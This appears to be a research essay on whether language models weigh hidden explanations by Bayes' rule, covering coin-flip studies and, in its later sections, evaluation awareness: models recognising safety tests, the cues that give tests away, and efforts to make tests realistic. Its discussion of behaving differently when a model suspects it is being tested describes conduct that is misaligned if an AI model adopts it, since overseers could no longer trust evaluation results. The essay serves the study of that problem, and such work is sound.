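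Hubinger and colleagues do not regard people's belief that they live in a simulation as a problem in itself. Some people already believe this, and an accurate predictor should include them. Real people who saw the value would have the same grounds for suspicion as predicted ones, so the prediction may even be correct. But the user wanted to know what researchers would write, or what the market would do, if nobody read the forecast. People who believe that someone outside is watching may drop their work, write for that observer, or try to influence the world in which the predictor runs.

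Predicted people might also notice errors in the prediction, such as small inconsistencies that real people never encounter, which would make them behave differently from real people. The predictor controls the mental states of the people it predicts, so it could have them overlook the errors. Hubinger and colleagues think a capable predictor could probably do this, but that it might make the rest of the prediction less accurate.

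Interview questions, like improbable numbers, could reveal a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine somebody running a company by having a language model predict an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might realise from the questions that his answers are running a company, and infer that he is in a simulation. It is unclear how he would react. Hubinger and colleagues recommend using conditions that would be plausible in the real world and would not make anyone suspicious. This is easier when a user writes the condition out than when developers impose it by training on human ratings, because nobody states the condition in training and a suspicious one could arise by accident.

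## Whether language models infer hidden causes from coin flips and mixed text

The figures for hoaxes, wars and hidden AIs apply to a predictor that follows Bayes' rule exactly. To test whether real language models do this, researchers need to know the right answer, so they have mostly used coin flips and short artificial texts.

### Two sources for one string

Suppose a text of H's and T's comes from one of two sources. One always alternates, starting with H, and the other flips a fair coin for each letter. The alternating source has a prior probability of 1 percent. Each letter that fits the pattern has probability 1 under the alternating source and 1/2 under the coin, so it doubles the odds that the text comes from the alternating source.

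| Letters that fit so far | Odds of the alternating source | Its probability | Chance that the next letter fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% | 54% |
| 6 | 64 to 99 | 39% | 70% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% | 96% |
| 14 | 16,384 to 99 | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The alternating source becomes more likely than not at the seventh letter. With a prior of one in a thousand, this would happen at the tenth letter, and with a prior of one in a million, at the twentieth. A single letter out of place rules out this source, however long the pattern has lasted.

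An observer sees only the last column, because the predictor never names a source. A real model could get many of these predictions right by copying the letter from two places back, without representing an alternating source. So whether a model's probabilities match Bayes' rule is a separate question from whether it represents the hidden cause. Training a model as an assistant might change its probabilities, its internal representation, or both.

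Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, came close to testing this example. They showed GPT-3.5 sequences of heads and tails that repeated a simple pattern and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced them. As the sequences grew longer, the model's answer changed abruptly from a confident "random process" to a confident "algorithm". When asked to continue patterns such as heads-tails-tails, the model produced random-looking flips after a short prompt and repeated the pattern after a longer one. Only 3 of the 64 possible six-flip continuations fit such a pattern, so the model was unlikely to repeat it by chance.

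Bigelow and colleagues took the abrupt change as a sign that the model selects the most probable explanation, whereas an ideal predictor averages over all of them. The difference matters for improbable prompts. If fraud has a probability of 20 percent, an averaging predictor writes a fraudster's continuation one time in five, while a selecting predictor never does. But the table shows that averaging can also look abrupt. Whatever the prior, the probability of the alternating source rises from 10 percent to 90 percent after only six or seven matching letters. An abrupt change is evidence of selection only if it is faster than that.

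### Hidden topics behind examples

The idea that language models infer hidden causes from a prompt goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). A 2023 survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, credits Xie, Liang and colleagues as the first to explain learning from examples in a prompt this way. In the 2021 paper's example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although nobody trained it on this task.

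Xie and colleagues modelled each training document as having a hidden topic that determines how one word leads to the next. To predict such documents, a model has to infer the topic from the words so far. Given a list of names and nationalities, it infers the topic they share and uses that topic to continue the list.

Such prompts are themselves improbable conditionals. In an ordinary biography, a person's nationality is followed by an occupation, not another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictor still finds the right topic if each example gives more evidence for it than the awkward joins between examples can give against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an example gives five bits of evidence for the right topic and a join can favour a wrong one by at most two. Each example then gains at least three bits, and seven examples overcome a prior of one in a million.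 If a join could favour a wrong topic by six bits, the proof would not guarantee that the predictor finds the right one, however many examples the prompt contained.

The proof also assumes that the topic has a prior above zero and that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. The result concerns only the most probable answer, so a model could satisfy it and still give that answer far too much or too little probability. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

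Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden topics. The networks learned from examples in a prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden topics in the training documents. Larger networks learned from examples better than smaller ones, even when they predicted the training text no better.

### Whether the probabilities match

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, read the probabilities of heads and tails directly from open models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. Before any flips were shown, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on models without assistant training, which gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent. Showing the models flips worked better, and three were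 enough to bring the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true rate, though even a hundred did not make them match it.

They then changed the coin halfway through a run of 100 flips, from 75 percent heads to 25 percent. Under Bayes' rule with a fixed coin, every flip would count equally and the estimate would end near 50 percent. The models' estimates moved towards the new rate much faster. Gupta and colleagues fit this, in some cases almost perfectly, by multiplying the weight of all earlier flips by a discount factor before adding each new one. Among the models without assistant training, the best-fitting factor ranged from 0.33 to 0.88, which gives all the flips seen so far a combined weight of about one and a half to eight flips.

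Giving recent flips more weight can be reasonable if the source may change without notice, and in this experiment it did change. But a memory of one or two flips is too short for nearly any coin.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reached a harsher conclusion with a different test. Suppose a model is given 50 flips and predicts heads with 60 percent probability. It then generates the next 20 flips, takes them as input as if they were real data, and predicts again. Averaged over many such runs, the prediction should still be 60 percent, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin. Probability theorists call this the martingale property, and any predictor that treats the order of the data as irrelevant must have it.

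Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 real coin flips and 25 the model invented, most models passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. With 100 invented flips, failures were more common. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short written records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian.

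They noted that small errors accumulate over long texts. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong at least once in 22 percent of 25-step runs and 63 percent of 100-step runs, and writing a whole textbook takes far more than 100 steps.

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. A model that discounts old flips can pass the martingale test. If it gives heads 60 percent, a head raises its estimate and a tail lowers it by amounts that balance on average. But the order of the flips still affects its predictions. With a discount of 0.5 and no initial preference, it gives heads 22 percent after two heads followed by two tails, and 78 percent after the same flips in the opposite order. Bayes' rule for a fixed coin gives 50 percent both times. Forgetting also keeps a model from becoming as certain as it should. Falck and colleagues found that the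 uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as the record grew.

The evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. Gupta and colleagues compared models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found no clear benefit from scale. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger models in five families updated more consistently with their own stated likelihoods. But their measure is a correlation, so a model that made every update half as large as it should be could still get a perfect score.

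Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found errors of this kind in *BayesBench*. They gave seven assistant-trained models of 3 to 70 billion parameters a hundred coin flips, one per turn of a conversation. The smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 50 percent, while the larger models' often overshot towards 0 or 100 percent. After 75 heads in 100 flips, an ideal observer would have estimated about 75 percent.

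### Explanations that start out unlikely

The controlled coin tests mostly compare models with an observer who starts with no strong opinion about the coin. The cases in which a predictor infers fraud or a hidden AI start from a prior of one in a thousand or less, and there is much less evidence about priors that low.

Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the discount they measured also applies to the odds between two explanations, but if it did, the effect would be large. In the alternating example, a discount of 0.88 would weaken the prior along with the evidence from earlier letters. An explanation with a prior of 1 percent would reach even odds at the fifth matching letter instead of the seventh, and one with a prior of one in a million at the tenth instead of the twentieth. The model would accept far-fetched explanations too early, but it could never become more than about 99.7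 percent sure of them.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) reports a test in which a strong prior disappeared in this way. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first gave a belief of 0.96 to the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51. If the question is simply whether the claim is true, evidence that cancels out should leave the belief at 0.96. The researchers instead combined prior and evidence explicitly, with about equal weight, and got 0.74. By either standard, the model nearly discarded its prior. The test covered one claim and one model, so it shows only that such a failure can happen.

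Newer models may err in the other direction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how far sixteen pieces of scientific evidence move a model towards the correct answer, regardless of where it started. The unit is the deciban, another name for Jaynes's decibel. Qwen3, without its reasoning mode, moved 4.4 decibans on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 moved least, by 1.4 decibans, or a factor of 1.4. An explanation with a prior of 1 percent would rise to 2.7 percent in Qwen3 and 1.4 percent in Claude Opus 5. The result does not show which model was right, because a large movement is an overreaction if the evidence is weak.

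The size of such differences affects the earlier calculations. If the prior probability of a hidden AI is one in a thousand and people would produce a particular solution one time in a million, a predictor given that solution should assign the AI a probability of 99.9 percent. A model that counted only a third of the 20 bits of evidence would assign it about 9 percent. A user who knew the prior and the likelihoods exactly could still be wrong about what the model would infer.

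*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude gave posteriors close to those implied by the priors and likelihoods they stated. But in another of its experiments, 99 percent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96 percent of Claude's were infinite, because the models gave the evidence zero probability under one of the explanations. An infinite ratio overrides any prior above zero, so these answers cannot show whether a model would have taken a small prior into account.

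### What a model holds inside

A model can identify a hidden cause and still fail to use it. In one of Samanta and colleagues' tests, a model was given 50 film ratings by someone who belonged to one of four types of viewer. It had to identify the type and predict that person's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but their predictions did not improve reliably, even when the researchers asked them to assume the type they had identified.

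Another test resembled deciding whether an author is honest or a hoaxer. A patient who reports the worst pain ever may be critically ill or a hypochondriac with a minor complaint. Larger models recognised the patient's style of speaking more reliably, but they tended to rate moderately urgent cases as either too urgent or not urgent enough.

These tests rely on a model's answers, but researchers can also train a simple classifier to read beliefs from its internal activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) does this for models playing games against each other, and compares their stated and internal beliefs with the updates Bayes' rule requires. A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use.

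Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, went further by changing models' beliefs and observing the effects. They separated a belief's content (the prediction it gives now) from its weight (how many new observations it counts for). Someone who has seen one head in two flips and someone who has seen twenty in forty both expect heads half the time. After one more head, the first should expect heads 60 percent of the time and the second 51 percent.

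Researchers gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 flips, either as a full record or as a count of heads and tails. They then added new flips and measured how far each prediction moved. An ideal observer would give either form the weight of exactly 64 flips. The models gave the record the weight of 20 to 53 flips, depending on the model, and the count the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

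The effect on predictions can be large. Suppose that 48 of the first 64 flips were heads, and the next 16 contain only 4 heads. An ideal observer would now put the probability of heads at 65 percent. An observer who treated the first 64 flips as worth 9 would put it at 44 percent, and one who treated them as worth 151 would put it at 70 percent.

Li and colleagues concluded that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out its weight again each time from the text. To test this, they added a steering vector, a pattern of activity that made a model predict as if it had read a record with more heads. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new flips undid the change, while a neutral passage about a library left it in place. The change lasted in a larger model, where most layers keep a running memory instead of looking back at earlier text.

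If this held for more complicated beliefs, it would weaken the case for editing a predictor's internal state so that it assumes no AI takes over. The edit might produce the right answer at first and then stop working after a few lines of contrary text.

The models did much better when they first wrote down the number of heads and tails. The 64 flips were then worth 58 to 67 flips, whichever form they came in. The models' answers followed the written count even when it was wrong.

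### After training as an assistant

Gupta and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they fitted their discount factor to three models before and after training them to follow instructions. The table converts each factor into the number of undiscounted flips that would carry the same total weight as all the past flips.

| Model | Factor before | Worth in flips | Factor after | Worth in flips |
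|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Training shortened the memory of Llama and Gemma but lengthened Mistral's, and three pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Trained models also gave more weight to a statement of the coin's bias, especially when told that the coin always or never landed on heads. That makes them better at following a prompt's claims about the world, which an untrained predictor may treat as just more text.

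Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3 model, and suggested instruction training as a possible cause. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is weaker evidence for this than one between two versions of the same model.

A chat model's prediction also depends on whether it is read from a continuation of the user's text or from the model's reply. When Li and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B continue the user's text, the probability it gave for the next flip followed a record of 64 flips fairly well. When they asked it how many heads to expect in the next hundred flips, its answer hardly depended on the record, though it did respond to a stated rate. Of the six models whose probabilities they could read, two had no usable next-flip prediction in either position, and a third was nearly deterministic. The study covered only chat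 models, so it could not show how much of this came from assistant training, or whether that training also changed the models' internal beliefs.

Taking part in a conversation can also bias how a model weighs the evidence. Samanta and colleagues had models predict how an online forum would judge a person who described a quarrel. The models favoured that person more when they replied as the story unfolded than when they only read the same story.

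## Contrived tests and surprising news given to current models

A safety researcher may give a model invented emails that offer it both a reason and an opportunity to do harm. A user may paste in a report of something that happened after the model's training data end. Both texts are improbable, and one explanation for either is that somebody made it up. Researchers can't calculate the ideal response as they can for a coin flip, but they know which texts they invented, so they can measure how often models identify them as invented.

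### The prompt as an explanation

Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a model given a sufficiently unlikely observation would infer that it was reading a prompt. People publish prompts and the answers they got, so a predictor's training data contains many examples. Suppose one document in a million in that data is a saved prompt, and one saved prompt in a thousand announces a solution to the alignment problem. Saved prompts announcing a solution then make up one document in a billion. If genuine announcements are rarer than that, an announcement is more likely to come from a prompt.

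A predictor that infers its input is a prompt might continue as the prompt's author would, by making the prompt longer. Hubinger and colleagues regarded this as an ordinary engineering problem, because a model that lengthens questions is of little use. AI companies have largely solved it, since assistants now answer questions. Every input to an assistant is a prompt, but the assistant may still have to infer whether the person who wrote it wants the work done or wants to see how the model behaves.

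### Checking is easier than faking

Hubinger and colleagues give the factorization of RSA-2048 as an example of something a prompt's author cannot fake. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, published as a challenge, that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the primes, but a computer given them could multiply them and confirm the answer in a fraction of a second.

Suppose a prompt is set in 2040, after somebody has found the primes. Its author can write a convincing news report about the discovery but cannot supply the primes, and readers could detect invented ones by multiplying them. Leaving the primes out is safer, but it is still evidence that the report was written for a prompt. If half of all genuine reports would print the primes, their absence doubles the odds that the report is a prompt. Ten such reports would raise the odds about a thousandfold, if whether each genuine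 report printed the primes were independent of the others.

Hubinger and colleagues suspect that telling real text from fake is usually easier than producing text that passes for real, though some problems work the other way round. For instance, anyone can quickly multiply two or three large primes, but nobody knows a fast way to tell from the product how many were multiplied. The same imbalance affects a model that reads its own earlier output. If it recognises its own writing, it may predict whatever it would say next, and then any continuation is an accurate prediction. A video with small violations of the laws of physics could similarly lead a model to infer that it comes from an animated film.

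Researchers have considered using a second model to screen prompts and pass on only those it takes for real text. This works only if the second model is at least as good as the first at telling prompts from real text. In 2026, researchers built a similar system to make safety tests more convincing.

### How often models mention a test

The simplest measurement is how often a model says, without being asked, that it may be in a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, said his group first saw this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. In perhaps 1 or 2 percent of cases, the model said the situation could be a test of whether it would abandon its goal.

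Later models did so more often. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute used Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and simulates everything else the tested model deals with, including the results of any commands it runs. The tested model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. It might be asked to make another model less inclined to preserve itself, and be given opportunities to sabotage the work.

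Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six open models on 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. They sampled three answers to each prompt and had another model score the answers for signs that the tested model suspected it was being tested.

| Model | Test | Share of cases that mention or hint at a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Apollo Research's tests | 1 to 2% |
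| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | research assistant, no written reasoning | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | research assistant, with written reasoning | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, early version | research assistant, no written reasoning | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, early version | research assistant, with written reasoning | 17.1% |
| Six open models | honesty benchmark | 0.2 to 6.1% |

The rows come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test in the institute's scenarios, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning. They also counted every mention, however tentative. Models often said they might be in a test, carried on with the task and later reasoned as if everything were real.

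Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The case appears in documentation that Anthropic published in 2026.

A model may also suspect a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues built a simple classifier from the models' internal activity, using 16 pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, the activity at some layer separated benchmark prompts from real conversations better than chance. The strength of this signal on a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer. But when they pushed three models' activity towards the "evaluator" side, those models showed more signs of suspecting a test.

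They also compared stages in the training of the Olmo models, whose developers release a copy from each stage. The versions trained only to continue text could already tell the two kinds of text apart to some extent, though they seldom wrote about it. Training on examples of good answers sharpened the distinction. The larger Olmo showed signs of suspicion in 0.9 percent of answers before any assistant training and 6.1 percent at the end.

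The opposite approach is to ask the model directly. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Needham and colleagues had models sort transcripts into tests and real use. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best models reached about 0.83 and people about 0.92.

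These figures measure how well models distinguish tests from real conversations, not how often they should believe they are in a test. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of tests and 20 percent of real conversations. A flagged conversation is a test 80 percent of the time if half of all conversations are tests, as they might be in an experiment, but only 0.4 percent of the time if one in a thousand is. An ideal predictor that had learned how rare tests are would need much stronger evidence than this to conclude that it was in one.

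### Scenarios too neat to be real

Test scenarios often contain evidence that they are tests. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* lists the reasons Claude gave when it judged scenarios to be tests. In 43 percent of cases it pointed to details and file paths that seemed designed to check whether it would leak information. In 37 percent it cited an artificial dilemma between conflicting instructions, and in 31 percent it called the scenario "unnaturally comprehensive" because it had everything a perfect test case would need. According to the post, short prompts that combine a sharp conflict of goals with outside pressure are very common in evaluations and very rare in real life. Rewriting the prompts did little to make them seem realistic because the tests depended on that conflict.

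This explanation amounts to a likelihood ratio, which can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that one job in a thousand is a test. Suppose also that the model finds both a motive for misbehaving and a way to get away with it in one test in five, but in only one genuine job in 100,000. Every million jobs then include 200 such tests and about 10 such genuine jobs, so a model that finds both has about a 95 percent chance of being in a test. The improbability floor is one in 5,000. If designers reworked the scenarios until one genuine job in 1,000 looked the same, the chance of being in a test would fall to about 17 percent.

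An impossible request is an extreme case, because hardly anyone makes one seriously. In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau describes how OpenAI's o3, asked to make a password-hashing function run impossibly fast, called the task a trick and "likely a honeypot", meaning bait for a misbehaving model.

Souly and colleagues separated two sources of suspicion. The environment may seem artificial, for example because a tool result looks fake or a simulated user doesn't behave like a real one, and the task may be something no real user would yet give a model. They first rebuilt the environment by copying the system prompt (the standing instructions) and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and ran ordinary jobs from their own staff through the simulation. When shown a simulated job beside a real one, most models picked out the simulation less often than chance, and the best,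 the early Opus 4.5, did so 62 percent of the time.

The sabotage scenarios ran in the same environment, but the models still recognised them as tests, and many explained that the stakes were much higher than in the real jobs. Souly and colleagues think this suspicion may be unavoidable until people really use models for such work. They add that the suspicion would do no harm if the same tasks were equally common in tests and in real use, because models would then be equally suspicious in both. In Bayesian terms, the task's likelihood ratio would be 1.

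### Changing the realism

If models suspect a test because it is improbable, their suspicion should fall when researchers make the test more plausible. Anthropic researchers found that when they gave Petri real system prompts, tool descriptions and code, another model judged its tests more realistic than genuine transcripts 32.8 percent of the time, up from 4.6 percent. Tests indistinguishable from real use would score 50 percent.

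*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used a method close to the screening that Hubinger and colleagues had suggested. At each step, Petri's simulating model drafts several versions of what to send. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the simulator revises it, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. Because the judge is a copy of the tested model, it should detect whatever that model would detect. The table shows how often the tested model then judged a complete test more realistic than a real conversation.

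| Tested model | Standard Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Every model became worse at spotting the tests, but none came near 50 percent. In another run, with eleven rounds of criticism per step, a judge model also scored how strongly the tested model voiced suspicion, on a scale equivalent to 0 to 100. The average score fell from 24 to 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 13 to 2 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 19 to below 1 for Opus 4.7.

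This comes close to varying improbability alone, but the revisions changed more than realism. The harmful requests became less blunt and came more gradually, over longer conversations, so the models may have become less suspicious partly because they had less reason to be. Ahlqvist and colleagues partly ruled this out by showing that the models also became worse at spotting the tests in cases that had kept their original purpose.

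Another of their experiments held the task fixed by starting simulations from the first message of each of 50 real programming sessions and comparing each simulation with the original session. Even with the better of their two methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 judged the simulation more realistic less than 20 percent of the time. Because the request was the same, only the environment could have revealed the simulation. In a similar comparison by Souly and colleagues, older models' judgments were close to chance. The newer models may be better at recognizing simulations, but the two studies also asked different questions and used different real sessions.

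Their other method was to run the tested model inside the real programming assistant, so that its system prompt and tool descriptions matched real use exactly. This made the tests harder to spot, though the effect was clear only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and the models voiced about as much suspicion as before. Revising the simulated events reduced voiced suspicion for every model. For Opus 4.7 in the real programming assistant, the average suspicion score fell from 31 to 1. In these experiments, a realistic system prompt and tools apparently affected what the models said less than believable events did. Souly and colleagues, however, had found that models mentioned tests less often with the copied system prompt and tools than with standard Petri.

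### A question that looked like a benchmark

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that take long web searches to find. The question was so specific that the model suspected it was an exam question, a benchmark item or a test question with no answer. The model then correctly identified the benchmark.

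The kind of detail in a question matters here, not the amount. Someone who can list several obscure facts about a person or event usually knows which one it is and doesn't need to ask. A benchmark's author starts from the answer and chooses clues that lead to it, so they are much more likely than a curious user to write such a question.

The failure to find an answer is further evidence. According to Context Studios' blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis*, the suspicion arose only after hundreds of failed searches. Suppose the wording had left the odds at four to one against a benchmark. If hundreds of searches would fail for 80 percent of benchmark questions and 10 percent of genuine ones, the odds become two to one in favour. The failed searches would be even stronger evidence that the question is unanswerable, since searches for its answer would always fail.

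### News from after the training data end

A true report can look as contrived to a model as a test does. In the newspaper trial by Hubinger and colleagues, the model often rejected an article because of a date after 2022, even if nothing else in the text hinted at when it was written. When they told GPT-3.5 to write from the future, it also tended to use "today" to mean its own present.

Whether a late date should count against a text depends on what the model assumes about how its data are collected. If it assumes that its data stop at a fixed date, text from after that date has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can convince the model that the text is genuine. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor has good reason not to assume this. Developers might extend the training data, or take a model trained on text up to 2021 and train it further on text from 2022. An assistant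 has a simpler reason, since people use it only after its data end.

Even if a report's date is plausible, the model still has to judge whether the event happened. Suppose that, as far as the model knows, the event has a one in a thousand chance of happening in any month. One in twenty of the reports that users paste in is invented, and one in a thousand invented reports describes this event. If the event happened, one in fifty genuine reports would be about it. The table gives the probability that a report of the event is invented, for different amounts of time the model thinks have passed.

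| What the model assumes | Chance that the event happened | Chance that the report is invented |
|---|---|---|
| One month since its data end | 0.1% | 72% |
| Two years since its data end | 2.4% | 10% |
| Its data include the event | certain | 0.3% |

In the first row, the model calls a true report a fake without making any mistake in its reasoning. This seems absurd to readers who have seen the news because they have the information in the last row. A model that assumes too little time has passed is wrong about the date, and the table shows how much this error can matter, but the model still applies Bayes' rule correctly when it reaches the wrong verdict from that date.

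The probability that a report is fake also depends on what people tend to invent, so surprising news should arouse suspicion mainly when it is the kind that people make up. If only one invented report in 50,000 described this event, the probability of a fake in the first row would drop from 72 percent to 5 percent, which is the share of all reports that are invented. The event would be just as improbable, but an invented report would be no more likely than a real one to describe it, as with the newspaper that named Smith as the lottery winner.

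More reports from the same user add little evidence, because a user who invented one could have invented them all. Results from the model's own searches would be better evidence, since the user doesn't control them, but in a Petri test the simulator writes those too. If a model gives such a test a probability of one in a thousand, search results cannot lower the probability of a fake much below the chance that a simulator would have chosen this story.

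Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model on text in order of date, so that it always predicts text newer than what it has already read. It would then learn how often the world surprises a well-informed reader. They worry that the model would mostly learn to predict text from just after the text it had already seen. A model used two years after its training data end has to predict across a much longer gap.

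### Surface features or weighed explanations

All of these results may have a simpler cause. Models may have learned to associate certain wording, layouts and dates with tests and fakes, and may react to those cues without weighing how likely each explanation is.

Devbunova showed how easily researchers can mistake a classifier that detects the form of a prompt for one that detects tests. Benchmark questions, unlike real requests, usually have a fixed form, such as multiple choice. She trained a classifier in the usual way, on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B for benchmark questions and ordinary chats. When she rewrote real requests as benchmark questions, the classifier labelled 94.5 percent of them as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, but without the fixed form, had almost no effect. When she trained the classifier on data in which both tests and real requests came in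 both forms, the error fell to 7.2 percent.

She concluded that the model may represent whether a text is a test, but that the usual method cannot show it. Even the better classifier is not conclusive, because she tested it on held-out examples from the same four collections it was trained on, and it might have learned what each collection looks like. Her objection applies to much of the earlier evidence, including the classifier results of Heidari and colleagues, who compared benchmark prompts with real chats. It may also apply to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), in which a classifier labeled as tests 100 percent of insider-trading prompts and 94 percent of prompts about deliberate underperformance, but only 37 percent of prompts from a collection of AI lies. Some of those prompts were dialogues scripted by another model, which could make them look artificial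 for reasons unrelated to the test.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found the same weakness in the models' own judgments. They had 37 open models sort the chat conversations from the experiment by Needham and colleagues. The best model scored 0.71, against 0.82 for people. Training as an assistant raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17, while ten times as many parameters added only about 0.07. On Devbunova's collections, in which form and purpose vary separately, the best score fell to 0.62, and several good detectors dropped to chance because they had mostly been recognising the form. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 0.68 to 0.51.

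Relying on form can be reasonable. Outside such experiments, a multiple-choice question with four options usually is a test, so a predictor should count its form as evidence. The predictor goes wrong on the rewritten requests because they hardly ever occur outside experiments. The two accounts differ on whether a model gives each feature the right weight and combines it with everything else it knows. The table lists experiments for which they predict different results.

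| Change to the input | If the model weighs explanations | If it reacts to surface features |
|---|---|---|
| Add an ordinary reason for a suspicious coincidence | Suspicion falls | Suspicion hardly changes |
| Reword a message without changing its meaning | Suspicion stays the same | Suspicion may rise or fall |
| Tell the model that tests are ten times as common | The odds of a test rise tenfold for every input | The effect depends on the wording and the input |
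| Replace the event in a news report, keeping its date and style | Suspicion follows how likely the event was | Suspicion stays the same |

Nayan and colleagues came close to running two of these experiments. When they replaced questions about a model's situation with neutral paraphrases, accuracy changed in different directions for different models and fell significantly in 13 of 36. They also told models outright that they were being tested. If this raises the odds of a test by the same factor for every input, it doesn't change how the inputs rank from least to most test-like, so the sorting score should stay the same. The score fell in 21 of 35 models and rose in the other 14, by up to about 0.1 either way. Some of these changes may be noise, but the larger ones suggest that the statement acted as one more feature of the text.

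The newspaper trial supports the same conclusion. The model that treated late dates as suspicious accepted an article about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections that was dated to a year without midterms. A reader weighing explanations should have found this article much more suspicious than one with a late date.

Most of these models are small or old, and there is better evidence that larger ones weigh alternative explanations. In tests by Souly and colleagues, models said they were suspicious because the stakes of the task were high. The Claude models that Ahlqvist and colleagues tested voiced less suspicion when the simulated events became more believable. However, the stated reasons may not be the real ones, and they do not show how much weight a model gave to the alternatives. A more direct test would give a large model the same scenario twice, once with a mundane reason that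 is enough to explain the convenient evidence and once without it.
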